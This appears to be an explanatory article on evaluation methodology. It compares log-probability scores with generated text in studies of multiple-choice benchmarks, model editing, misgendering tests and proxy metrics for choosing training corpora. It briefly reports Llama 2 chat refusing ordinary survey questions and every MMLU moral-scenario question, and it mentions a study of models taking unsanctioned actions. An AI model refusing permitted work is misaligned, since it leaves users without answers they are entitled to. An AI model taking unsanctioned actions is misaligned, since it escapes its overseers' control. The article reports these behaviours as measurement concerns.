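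Position can greatly affect a word's probability. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of "Wait" at different points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In reasoning that led to a correct answer, the average was 15.4% directly after a paragraph break, 2.15% after a full stop and 0.03% over all positions. None of these numbers is the share of replies that contain the word. Even at 0.03% per position, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would contain it about three times on average.

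It also helps to check how often the model writes anything in the expected place. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose a number from a range, computes the probability of every possible number instead of sampling. It also reports the probability that the reply is a bare number. For a range of 30, this probability ran from 0.211 to nearly 1 in the instruction-tuned models and settings the study analyzed, and was below 0.0001 in one it excluded. At 0.211, a model's preferences among the numbers describe only about a fifth of its replies. Similarly, a table of first-word probabilities describes the start of every reply but may give very little information about the second word.

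### When the marker word almost always appears

Now suppose that after more training, Model A and Model B both begin every reply in a sample of 100 with the marker word. The probabilities are the same on every prompt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that open with the marker word | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Probability | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Log-probability | −0.001 | −0.000001 |
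| Log-odds | 6.9 | 13.8 |

Log-probability can't rise above zero, so it has almost no room left to separate the models. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Model A's odds are 999 to 1 and Model B's are 999,999 to 1. When p is very small, 1 − p is almost 1, so the log-odds and the log-probability are nearly equal. The gap between them widens as p grows, and the log-odds rise without limit as p approaches 1.

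Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, used log-odds to study how Llama 2 chat models respond when a prompt asks for a fact but forbids the correct answer. They point out that moving from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log-probability by only 0.01 nats, though the model's score for the token has to rise by 9.22 if all the other scores stay the same. They also prove that adding any amount c to one token's score raises that token's log-odds by exactly c. Under the softmax function, if the token's score is x and s is the sum of e raised to each of the other scores, then

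p / (1 − p) = eˣ / s, so log-odds = x − log s

and adding c to x adds c to the result. This holds whether the token starts out rare or common, which isn't true of probability or log-probability.

The same rule applies whether the marker word is very rare or nearly universal. In a hypothetical series of training steps, the marker word's log-odds start at −18, and each step raises its score by 9 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

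| Log-odds | Probability | Expected marker words in 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| −18 | 0.000000015 | 0.000015 |
| −9 | 0.00012 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 9 | 0.99988 | 999.9 |

The score rose by the same amount each time, but a researcher who only counted replies would probably see no change twice, then a sudden jump, then no further increase. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that replace parts of a model's internal activity, makes a similar point with a smaller change. Adding 2 to a score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting score.

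The difference at the ceiling can matter if somebody tries to remove the habit. Suppose an instruction such as "Don't use that word" lowers the marker word's score by 9 in both models. Model A's log-odds fall to −2.1 and it opens 11% of replies with the word, while Model B's fall to 4.8 and it still opens 99% of replies with it. In practice the same instruction may lower the score by different amounts in different models, so the researcher would have to add the instruction and count again to measure its effect.

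She can report that both models opened all 100 replies with the marker word, but that the odds of this opening are about 1,000 times higher in Model B. This doesn't justify saying that users will see a clear difference, because they would meet only about one more marker word per 1,000 replies from Model B. The log-odds, 13.8 for Model B and 6.9 for Model A, also don't show that Model B's habit is twice as strong. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, not the absence of the habit, so the ratio of two log-odds doesn't measure relative strength.

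If the software rounds a probability of 0.999999 to 1, the odds become infinite. She can avoid this by calculating x − log s directly from the model's scores.

### Choosing the headline number

"The habit has spread" is a claim about what the model does, so the main evidence for it should be the emission rate on ordinary prompts. When the count is zero, log-probabilities are useful support, as long as she also reports the corresponding probabilities.

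"Spread" can mean more replies or more kinds of prompt, and in the ten-prompt example the two meanings rank the models differently. Model B uses the marker word in more replies, but Model A has at least a 5% chance of using it on all ten prompts, compared with three for Model B. This count is the behavior frequency that Jones and colleagues use, and she should report it next to the emission rate if she means that the habit has reached new kinds of prompt.

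ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, OpenAI had rewarded the playful style only when the Nerdy instructions were present. It then tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins with and without those instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. This is good evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, because OpenAI counted the words in responses where the reward didn't apply.

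Overall usage figures would have been weaker evidence. Mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking because OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, which changed the model's instructions. "Goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, but an increase of that size could take a word from four replies in a million to eleven, or from 4% of replies to 11%.

For the claim "Training left a trace," the change in log-probability should be the headline result. The rise from −18 to −9 nats is direct evidence that the model's probabilities changed, which the two counts of zero don't show. To attribute the change to the marker word in the training examples, she would also need control strings that the training should not have affected.

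Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, looked for such a trace after a behaviour had returned to its original rate. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on positive film reviews and then on negative ones, stopping when the share of positive text in the model's output was within half a percentage point of its original value. They then scored the positive reviews from the first round of training. The average log-probability per token was −3.000 in the original model and −2.874 in the fine-tuned model with the longest first round. Over a 200-token review, the difference adds up to about 25 nats, although the fine-tuned model wrote positive text about as often as the original.

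The same pattern appeared with negative reviews, safe answers to harmful requests, and deliberately bad advice, in three repetitions of each. Models with a longer first round also relearned the original behaviour faster, so a trace that doesn't show up in the output can still affect later training.

The film-review result would be more convincing if the experiment had also scored positive reviews that neither round used, as a control. The second round also consisted of film reviews, and training on any reviews might make all reviews more probable. The log-probability did rise steadily with the length of the first round, but a model with a longer first round may also have needed a longer second round to undo it. The control would help separate memory of particular texts from familiarity with reviews in general.

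Before claiming that "Model B is further along than Model A", the researcher has to say what "further along" means. If it means that more replies show the habit, the emission rate should be the main result, and at the ceiling the two models are tied as far as 100 replies can show. If it means that the model favours the marker word more strongly on a given prompt, she should use the log-odds, which put Model B ahead at the ceiling.

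She should compare the log-odds prompt by prompt, because averaging them can bring back the earlier problem. Model B used the marker word more often across the ten prompts, but its mean log-odds are −5.8, compared with −2.2 for Model A. No single number can show that Model B's log-odds are higher on three prompts and lower on seven.

Researchers can also estimate odds from counts when the behaviour appears in some replies but not all. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which studies what leads models to take unsanctioned actions, reports effects as ratios of odds. It argues that this is more informative than a difference in percentage points, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. Increases from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, but they are very different for the people who receive the replies. The first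 adds 10 marker words per 1,000 replies and the second adds 170, so a headline figure in odds should appear with the emission rates.

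## Studies in which log-probability and generated text disagreed

Researchers have found similar disagreements in real models, on matters more important than a marker word. Methods based on a model's probabilities have often given different results from methods based on its generated text in multiple-choice exams, tests of edited facts and tests of pronoun use. The cause varies with the type of test, so no single correction works for all of them.

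### Replies that don't begin with the answer

Researchers often score multiple-choice benchmarks by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each option letter as the first token of its reply, and taking the most probable letter as its answer. This works well if the reply begins with a letter. Suppose the model instead begins with "Sure" 98% of the time, with "C" 1.2% of the time and with "A" 0.8% of the time. Comparing the letters gives C. But if nine out of ten replies that begin with "Sure" go on to choose A, the model chooses A in about 89% of all its replies.

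Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable letter differed from the answer a model wrote under greedy decoding. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model and three models from Mistral. Some questions came from MMLU, and 414 were survey questions about public issues.

On the survey questions, the two answers differed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 and 13% of the time for the largest. On MMLU, the prompt told the models to give only a single letter, and the results were as follows:

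| Model | Answers that differed | Accuracy by written answer | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The first token gave a lower accuracy for every model, and the gap was widest for the two smaller Llama 2 models. For Mixtral, the two methods gave different answers on one question in eleven, but their accuracies were only 0.4 points apart because most of those differences cancelled out. The choice of method therefore matters little for measuring Mixtral's overall score, but it does matter for studying which questions the model gets wrong.

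Refusals explain much of the mismatch on the survey questions. The smallest Llama 2 had the highest refusal rate, at 51%. The survey included "Refused" among the options, but a model that declines in its own words doesn't usually begin with that option's letter. Another letter may be the most probable, in which case the researcher records an opinion that the model declined to give. A considerable number of mismatches remained even without the refusals, so there were other causes too.

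The smallest Llama 2 model also refused every question in the MMLU section on moral scenarios, so its written answers there scored zero. That score is right for a claim about how often users get a correct answer, but it is probably too low for a claim about what the model has learned. The first-token score may be more informative for the second kind of claim.

Wang and colleagues also found that telling the models to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six but didn't remove it. Showing them a sample question with the answer "C" increased it for most. With the sample, the largest Llama 2's first token pointed to C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the instruction to start with a letter, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A researcher who looked only at first tokens could have mistaken the effect of the sample for the model's opinions.

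They needed a detector to identify which option each written reply gave. Searching the replies for the text of the options was right only 55% of the time, and those errors alone would have produced a large mismatch. They therefore labelled 2,070 replies by hand and fine-tuned a small language model on part of them. It was right on 99% of the replies not used in training, and training on only 80 labelled replies was enough to reach 96%.

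*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, found a wider gap in Google's Gemma 7B. The model's MMLU accuracy was 30.2% when scored by first-token probability and 50.8% when scored by its written answers. Guessing would give about 25%. Gemma usually began its replies with "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Scoring the third token instead made the results slightly more consistent across rewordings of a question, but still less consistent than the written answers.

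The follow-up measured consistency as the entropy of a model's answers to several versions of a question. The entropy is zero if the answer never changes. When the order of the options changed, Gemma's entropy was 0.87 based on first tokens and 0.56 based on written answers. For Mistral 7B v0.2, whose first tokens usually matched its written answers, both methods gave 0.52.

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, got the opposite result with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model it was, for example, female, Hispanic or a refugee, and then asked it 1,800 MMLU questions. The standard deviation of its accuracy averaged 1.3 percentage points when they compared the log-probabilities of the option letters, and 2.0 points when the model generated its answers. Sampling may have caused some of the extra variation, because they generated the answers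 at temperature 0.1 instead of greedily. The log-probability scores are more reliable because they varied less, but they are not necessarily more valid.

The choice of task affected the results more than the scoring method did. With four other models, only 5 of 720 comparisons between personas showed a significant difference in MMLU accuracy. When the researchers told the models the *user's* sex or origin and asked for salary advice, 111 of 400 comparisons showed a significant difference. MMLU accuracy would therefore have been a poor proxy for bias in advice even if both ways of scoring it had agreed perfectly.

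The models in the two 2024 studies are now old. Mismatch was generally lower in the larger models, which followed instructions better, so newer models may begin with a letter as instructed. But many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, so their first token is very weak evidence of the answer. The first study also tested only first-token scores. Scoring the full text of each option avoids the problem with letters, although the model may still phrase its answer differently.

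### Tests that supply the correct answer

*Model editing* changes a fact that a model has learned, such as whom someone married, without retraining the whole model. Researchers usually test an edit with teacher forcing, in which they give the model the question and the new answer, then report the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranked first. As with the Pythia passage, supplying the correct text can hide the consequences of the model's own mistakes, although this share isn't a log-probability.

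Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual test of model editing with a realistic one, in which the edited model answers in its own words. They applied six editing methods to three models, using questions that each model had answered wrongly before the edit. The average success rate fell from 95.6% on the usual test to 38.9% on the realistic one. For Llama-2-7b-chat, it fell from 96.8% to 38.5%.

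The two tests can also rank editing methods differently. On Llama-3-8B, GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory, scored 99.9% on the usual test and 1.8% on the realistic one. MEMIT, which changes the model's existing parameters, scored 96.7% and 64.9%.

The difference in results can't be attributed to teacher forcing alone, because the two tests differ in four ways. In the realistic test, the model sees instructions before the question, builds on its own tokens, and stops on its own, and another AI model judges the whole answer. In the usual test, the model sees only the question, builds on correct tokens supplied by the researcher, and stops at the length of the correct answer, and the score is the share of tokens that match.

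Yang and colleagues separated the effects by changing one thing at a time on Llama-3-8B, with 3,000 questions and five editing methods. Averaged over the five methods, their results are:

| Tokens supplied | End of the answer | Scoring | Question alone | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones | Correct length | Matching tokens | 97.1% | 80.5% |
| Model's own | Correct length | Matching tokens | 93.1% | 61.3% |
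| Model's own | Correct length | AI judge | 90.6% | 54.5% |
| Model's own | Where the model stops | AI judge | 29.8% | 34.4% |

The first and second rows differ only in the source of the tokens, so the difference between them is the effect of teacher forcing. It is 4 points when the question stands alone and 19 points when instructions come first. The effect is probably smaller for the question alone because that is the exact prompt used for the edit, so the model makes few early mistakes for teacher forcing to correct. The effect also depends on the method. With instructions, it is 8 points for ROME, another method that changes existing parameters, and 38 points for GRACE.

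The length of the answer mattered even more. Letting the model decide when to stop lowered the score by 61 points when the prompt was the question alone and by 20 when it included instructions. Cutting the answer off at the correct length also gives the model help it wouldn't have in use, because that length comes from the correct answer. Without the cut-off, edited models often gave the right answer and kept going. One model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen".

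A reply that repeats the right name should count as a failure if the developer claims that the edited model gives usable answers. If she claims only that the model has learned the new fact, the reply is hardly evidence against her, and the realistic test may be too strict. The controlled experiments also cover only one model, so the size of each effect may differ in other models.

Researchers also use teacher forcing to check that an edit has left *other* facts alone. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tried this check on a model that nobody had edited, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took 2,000 questions from a standard set, let the model answer freely, and had GPT-5 nano judge whether each answer agreed with the reference answer. About a third did. They then supplied the reference answers and counted how many of their tokens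 the model ranked first:

| Model's own answer | Reference tokens ranked first | Whole reference ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the reference | 40.6% | 0.5% |
| Disagreed with the reference | 37.6% | 0.0% |

The share of tokens is nearly the same whether or not the model gets the question right. Liu and colleagues explain that once the researcher has supplied "Massachusetts", for example, a model is likely to rank "Institute", "of" and "Technology" first whatever the question was. The last column shows the opposite problem, because the model almost never worded a correct answer exactly as the reference did. Mistakes by the AI judge could have narrowed the gap between the two groups, but hiding a large gap would take many mistakes.

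Their alternative, which also uses probabilities, measures how much editing the model changes its next-token probabilities right after the question. It needs no reference answer, and it better fits the claim that the model's behaviour on other questions stayed the same. However, a simple version covers only one position, so it could miss a change later in the answer.

### Sentences the model would not write

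A model misgenders someone when it uses the wrong pronouns or other gendered words for them. Some tests for misgendering compare the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made sentences, and others examine what the model writes. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, converted three existing datasets to run both kinds of test on the same material. They tested six open models with 7 billion parameters or more on four pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun.

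One example says that a person named Reise uses the pronouns xe/xem/xyrs and is very stoic. The next sentence has a gap: "___ rarely showed any emotion." In the probability-based test, the researcher fills the gap with each pronoun in turn and checks which version of the passage the model gives the highest probability per token. If it isn't the one with "Xe", the test counts the model as misgendering Reise. In the generation-based test, the researcher cuts the passage off before the gap, samples 50 tokens from the model and checks the first pronoun. A completion with no pronoun counts as correct.

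The two tests gave conflicting results on 20.2% of instances, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". Two unrelated tests could agree on the other 80% by chance. If each found correct pronouns in 90% of cases, they would agree 82% of the time. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also calculated a correlation between the two sets of yes-or-no results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The table gives the range of this correlation across models and pronouns, with the ready-made passages cut off before the gap.

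| Dataset | Sentences scored | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MISGENDERED | Ready-made, about people with names and stated pronouns | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| RUFF | Ready-made, about people known by their occupation | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| TANGO | Made from the models' own completions | 0.40 to 0.76 |

One reason for disagreement would remain even if both tests looked at exactly the same position. The probability-based test uses only the most probable pronoun, while sampling sometimes picks another. If the next word is going to be a pronoun and nothing after it matters, the chance that the two tests pick different pronouns is

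1 − P(most probable pronoun) / Σ P(pronoun), summed over all the pronouns that fit the gap

Suppose Reise's pronoun is "they", and the model assigns 60% of its total pronoun probability to "they" and 40% to "she". The probability-based test finds no misgendering, but 40% of sampled completions misgender Reise. A researcher could remove this part of the disagreement by reporting the 60% instead of only which pronoun was most likely.

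The words after the gap also cause disagreement. In the ready-made passage, "rarely showed any emotion" affects which pronoun scores highest. A model writing its own text chooses the pronoun before any of those words exist, and it may well go on to say something different about Reise. In TANGO, the scored sentence came from the model's own completion, and the two tests agreed much better. This suggests that a probability-based test predicts a model's writing better when the scored sentences resemble what the model would write.

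The comparison probably makes the advantage look too large, because the two TANGO tests aren't independent. If a model wrote "she", the researchers scored a sentence that the model had continued from "she", so the words after the pronoun may fit "she" best. The researchers also had to drop completions with no pronoun, and the datasets differ in their names and wording.

The near-zero correlations also need careful interpretation. If one test detects almost no misgendering, its results barely vary, and that alone can make the correlation low. Mixtral 8x22B, for instance, got every "xe" sentence in MISGENDERED right on the probability-based test, so the correlation couldn't be calculated.

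A more convincing version of the experiment would have a model write two sets of completions for the same prompts. The researcher would use one set to make the sentences for scoring and count misgendering in the other. If the two tests still agreed well, the agreement couldn't come from using the same completion in both.

### What people saw in the completions

A conflict between two tests doesn't show which one is wrong, so two of the researchers read 2,400 completions from MISGENDERED and RUFF. They marked whether each completion used the right pronoun, misgendered the person or used no pronoun, and noted any other gendered words. On 200 completions that both read, they agreed 96% of the time about pronouns and 98% about the other words.

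The automatic count of first pronouns turned out to have several faults:

- It missed completions in which the model began with the right pronoun and used a wrong one later.
- It flagged pronouns that referred to somebody else, or even to objects, as with a "them" that meant "things".
- It treated a completion as correct if the model avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or job. Llama 70B often did this for people whose pronoun was "xe", though it used the other pronouns correctly.

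If a model always repeats the name and never writes "xe", it has not used a wrong pronoun, but its output doesn't show that it can use the right one. A single rate of "correct" completions combines this avoidance with correct pronoun use, so researchers should report the two separately.

The readers also found misgendering that involved no pronouns. After a passage stating that Elizabeth's pronouns were he/him/his, some models generated text describing Elizabeth as a girl. The probability-based test can't detect this because it varies only the pronoun, and the automatic count can't because it counts only pronouns. Gendered words like "girl" appeared often in MISGENDERED, where people have names, and less often in RUFF. Subramonian and colleagues recorded these words separately from wrong pronouns because, as they acknowledge, whether a word misgenders a real person depends on the context.

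The automatic count therefore needed a better detector and a broader definition. The completions also continue short English passages of a few fixed kinds, so they don't show how often a chat assistant misgenders the people it talks to or about. The researchers recommend testing the model in dialogue to measure that.

### Probability scores that track generation

Some probability scores follow generated results closely. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, looked for a faster way to monitor a model during training than generating and grading answers at every stage. They tested eight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, saved at various points in training, on mathematics, facts, reading and programming. For each benchmark, they compared the usual score for generated answers with two scores based on probabilities. One was the share of questions on which the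 model gave the correct answer a higher probability per token than a few wrong answers. The other was the log-probability of the correct answer alone.

The table gives the correlation with the generated results over the course of training, averaged over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Correct answer against wrong ones | Correct answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.87 | −0.58 |
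| SQuAD (reading) | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.86 | −0.19 |

Comparing answers worked fairly well everywhere and saved a lot of time. On one graphics card, the programming test took nearly two hours with generated answers and less than a minute with the comparison, but the comparison only halved the time for the mathematics test. The log-probability of the correct answer was unreliable. On TriviaQA, it tended to fall during training even though the models answered more questions correctly.

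The log-probability of a correct answer can't show whether some wrong answer is more probable. A correct answer can become less probable and still overtake the wrong ones, and what the model writes depends on how probable the answers are relative to each other. For a similar reason, comparing the two sentences in a linguistic minimal pair works better than using the probability of a single sentence.

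Mathematics was the exception, probably because GSM8K's correct answers include the working. When Hangya and colleagues scored only the final number, the correlation for the correct answer alone dropped from 0.81 to 0.13. A worked solution gives the model many tokens to predict, and it has to follow the reasoning to predict them well.

These correlations don't show that the proxy score and the generated answers measure the same ability. Most abilities improve during training, so a model's scores on almost any two tests will rise together. In Hangya and colleagues' study, scores for generated answers to TriviaQA had a correlation of 0.86 with scores on a multiple-choice version of TriviaQA, whose wrong answers came from other questions at random, and 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a different exam. Since the different exam correlated almost as strongly, the correlation between the two versions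 of TriviaQA may come mostly from general improvement.

The wrong answers in that version of TriviaQA were also very easy to reject. For a question about the first European country to abolish capital punishment, they were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", which a model could reject without knowing anything about the history of punishment. More plausible answers, such as "Germany", "Italy" and "Poland", gave almost the same correlation. That is convenient for someone who only wants to follow a model's progress, but it is another sign that we can learn little from the correlation about whether a model knows particular facts.

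The two scores can also differ in value even when they are highly correlated. To predict the score for generated answers, the researchers fitted a straight line to the three previous checkpoints, which they had tested both ways. With plausible or random wrong answers, the average error was at most 5.4 percentage points. The method still needs some tests with generated answers, but fewer.

This success is compatible with the failures in other studies because the studies make different claims. A developer checking whether a model is improving needs the two scores to move in the same direction. A researcher measuring how often a model misgenders people needs them to agree on the level, and one testing whether a single edit worked needs them to agree on that case. The eight models were also small and had no training as chat assistants, so refusals and openings like "Sure" were unlikely to make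 the scores disagree. Hangya and colleagues left out safety tests and say that larger or instruction-tuned models might behave differently.

### A difference that only the likelihood shows

A probability score sometimes separates two models whose generated text looks the same. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, fine-tuned three small models to answer in Nepali written with Latin letters. They trained each model three times with different random seeds and tested it on 1,000 requests, each with one reference answer.

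The models split text into tokens differently, so a log-probability per token wouldn't be a fair comparison. Instead, they divided by the length of the text in bytes, which here is roughly the number of characters:

bits per byte = −(total log-probability of the references in nats) / (ln 2 × total bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, and a lower value means the model assigns the references a higher probability. The main score for the generated answers was chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters and words an answer shares with the reference.

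| Model | Bits per byte | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.779 | 30.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.821 | 30.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.842 | 29.02 |

Gemma ranked last on both scores. Llama was ahead of Qwen on bits per byte in every training run, by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.039 to 0.046). On chrF++, Llama was 0.09 points behind, with an interval from 0.50 behind to 0.31 ahead, so the generated answers didn't show which of the two was better.

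The average reference is about 330 characters long, so a difference of 0.042 bits per byte comes to about 14 bits, which would make a typical reference more than 10,000 times as probable under Llama. But Llama would still give it a probability of only around 1 in 10⁷⁷. In practice, neither model would ever write it, and the two models' outputs can be equally close to the reference.

Llama-3.2-3B may write better Nepali than Qwen, with chrF++ too noisy to show it, or it may only be better at predicting Nepali that someone else wrote. The larger Llama-3.1-8B allows a rough check. It beat Llama-3.2-3B by 0.053 bits per byte and 0.68 chrF++ points. At the same ratio, Llama-3.2-3B's lead over Qwen in bits per byte would correspond to about half a chrF++ point, which is outside the interval.

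That seems to favour the second explanation, but the evidence is weak. The interval accounts only for the choice of test questions, and chrF++ also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 points. With three runs per model, this variation could easily hide a half-point difference. The exchange rate may also differ for Qwen, which is from another model family.

The experiment can't show whether Llama writes better answers, because both scores are proxies for answer quality. A good answer worded differently from the reference scores badly on chrF++ and has no effect on bits per byte. Finding out would require Nepali speakers to rate both models' outputs without knowing which model wrote which.

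## What to do when counting finds nothing

Counts of a rare behaviour have a floor at zero, and a count of zero gives only an upper limit on the rate. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, at the score expected from guessing.

Measures based on probabilities can still vary when the count is zero, so they are useful in two situations. Developers compare training data on small models that can't yet do a task, to find out which data will work best for a large model. Safety researchers look for behaviours that are too rare to appear in testing but may appear once a model answers billions of requests. Both groups use probabilities they can measure to predict something they haven't observed, so they need evidence that the two are related.

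### Ranking training data with models that can't do the task

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers usually compare collections of training text, called corpora, on small models first. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora that differed in sources and filtering. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 1,050 models. Because they trained the largest size on every corpus, they could check whether the corpus that did best on small models also did best on the largest.

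They compared several ways of scoring a small model on multiple-choice questions. The table below applies them to one question and two invented models. The first model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.010 and the three wrong answers 0.020, 0.015 and 0.005. The second gives the correct answer 0.016 and the wrong ones 0.025, 0.012 and 0.007. (The study also adjusts for the length of each answer, which this example leaves out.)

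| Metric | Definition for one question | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct answer is the most probable, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the correct answer | As the name suggests | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Margin | Probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong one | −0.010 | −0.009 |
| Probability within the answer set | Probability of the correct answer divided by the total for all the answers | 20% | 27% |
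| Total probability | Sum over all the answers, right and wrong | 0.050 | 0.060 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models, but the second does better on all four other metrics. Even accuracy is based on comparing probabilities here, because the models never write an answer to these questions.

Magnusson and colleagues judged each metric by its *decision accuracy*. They took every possible pair of corpora and checked whether the small models put the two in the same order as the largest models did:

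decision accuracy = pairs in the same order / all pairs

The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right. The largest models were ranked by their accuracy on ten benchmarks, averaged over the three seeds.

Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly and took about 2% of the computation needed to train a model of the largest size. On some benchmarks, including MMLU, ranking by a likelihood metric ordered more than 80% of the pairs correctly with 0.01% of that computation, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model.

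For the smallest models, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability did at least as well as the other metrics on most benchmarks. Once the small models used more than about a tenth of the largest model's compute, accuracy, the margin and the probability within the answer set tended to do better. The first two metrics are therefore most useful while accuracy is near its floor, and a developer should expect to switch to one of the others later.

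The total probability can help choose a corpus even though it rises when a model finds wrong answers more probable. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much text on the subject the model has seen. If so, it can be useful without measuring whether the model knows any answers.

Hangya and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer, taken alone, did not reliably predict the answers a model generated. But they followed each model through training, while Magnusson and colleagues compared models of the same size trained on different text. A metric can work for one of these comparisons and fail for the other.

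### Noise and spread

Magnusson and colleagues use two quantities to explain much of why some benchmarks rank corpora better than others. *Noise* is how much a score varies when they train again on the same corpus with a different random seed. *Spread* is how much the average score differs from one corpus to another. A benchmark ranks corpora well when the spread is large compared with the noise.

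Suppose training on one corpus truly raises the score by 1 percentage point over training on another, and scores from repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two runs, one on each corpus, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the better corpus will come out ahead 76% of the time. If the standard deviation of the scores falls to a quarter of a point, it will come out ahead 99.8% of the time.

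Switching from accuracy to the probability of the correct answer often increased the spread or reduced the noise. Two programming benchmarks were too hard for the small models, so ranking corpora by accuracy worked little better than guessing. Ranking them by the probability of a correct program got about 80% of the pairs right.

The method doesn't work on every benchmark. SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, was hard to predict at every size. On two mathematics benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed close to chance whichever metric was used to score the small models. It rose above 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also changed the target from the large models' accuracy to the probability those models assigned to the correct answer. They leave open whether that change is justified. The higher figure shows that a small model's probabilities predict a large model's probabilities,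 but it is not yet evidence about which large model solves more problems.

The target ranking is also noisy. For some corpora, the accuracy of the largest models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most benchmarks, so even an ideal proxy wouldn't match the observed order every time.

### A good ranking doesn't give the level

Decision accuracy depends only on whether the corpora are ranked in the right order, however wrong the numbers are. If a small model trained on one corpus gives the correct answers a probability of 0.016, and one trained on another corpus gives them 0.010, the developer has some reason to choose the first corpus. She still doesn't know whether the large model will score 40% or 70%, or whether the better corpus will raise its score by one point or ten.

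Researchers usually predict a larger model's score by fitting a curve to the scores of models of several smaller sizes and extending it. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method. The standard version's predictions of the largest models' accuracy were off by 3.1 percentage points on average. For the same amount of computation, none of the eight was better for choosing between corpora than ranking them by results at one model size. However, a ranking at one size can't show that one corpus will overtake another as models grow.

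These results come from models of up to 1 billion parameters, all trained with the same ratio of text to model size. Leading models today are far larger, so a developer who relies on a likelihood metric for them is assuming that the corpora rank in the same order at that scale.

### Scoring an expert's solution

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) score a full worked solution instead of a short answer. The solution comes from an expert, which in their experiments is a stronger language model. Using teacher forcing, they record the tested model's predictions for each token given the expert's preceding tokens. One statistic is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most probable. They compute ten such statistics, each with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 proxies. The idea is that a model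 may assign high probability to an expert's steps before it can solve the problem itself.

On the same 25 corpora, the best of these proxies got more than 85% of the pairs right with about one hundred-thousandth of the largest model's computation. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much computation as the proxy to do as well. However, Patel and colleagues seem to have picked this proxy after seeing how all 80 performed, and the best of 80 will usually do better on the corpora used to pick it than on new ones.

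Another of their experiments shows how large this effect can be. They used proxies to rank 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks, then measured the rank correlation with the models' actual scores, where 1 means the same order. They first chose the proxies using all the scores. They then chose proxies again using only four of the benchmarks and some of the models, and tested those on the other two benchmarks.

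| Proxy | Chosen using all the scores | Tested on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Best single proxy | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The proxies were less accurate on new benchmarks than they had first appeared, but they still did much better than the models' loss on general web text, which had a correlation of 0.36. No single proxy was best for every benchmark, so a developer would need some scores from similar tasks to choose one.

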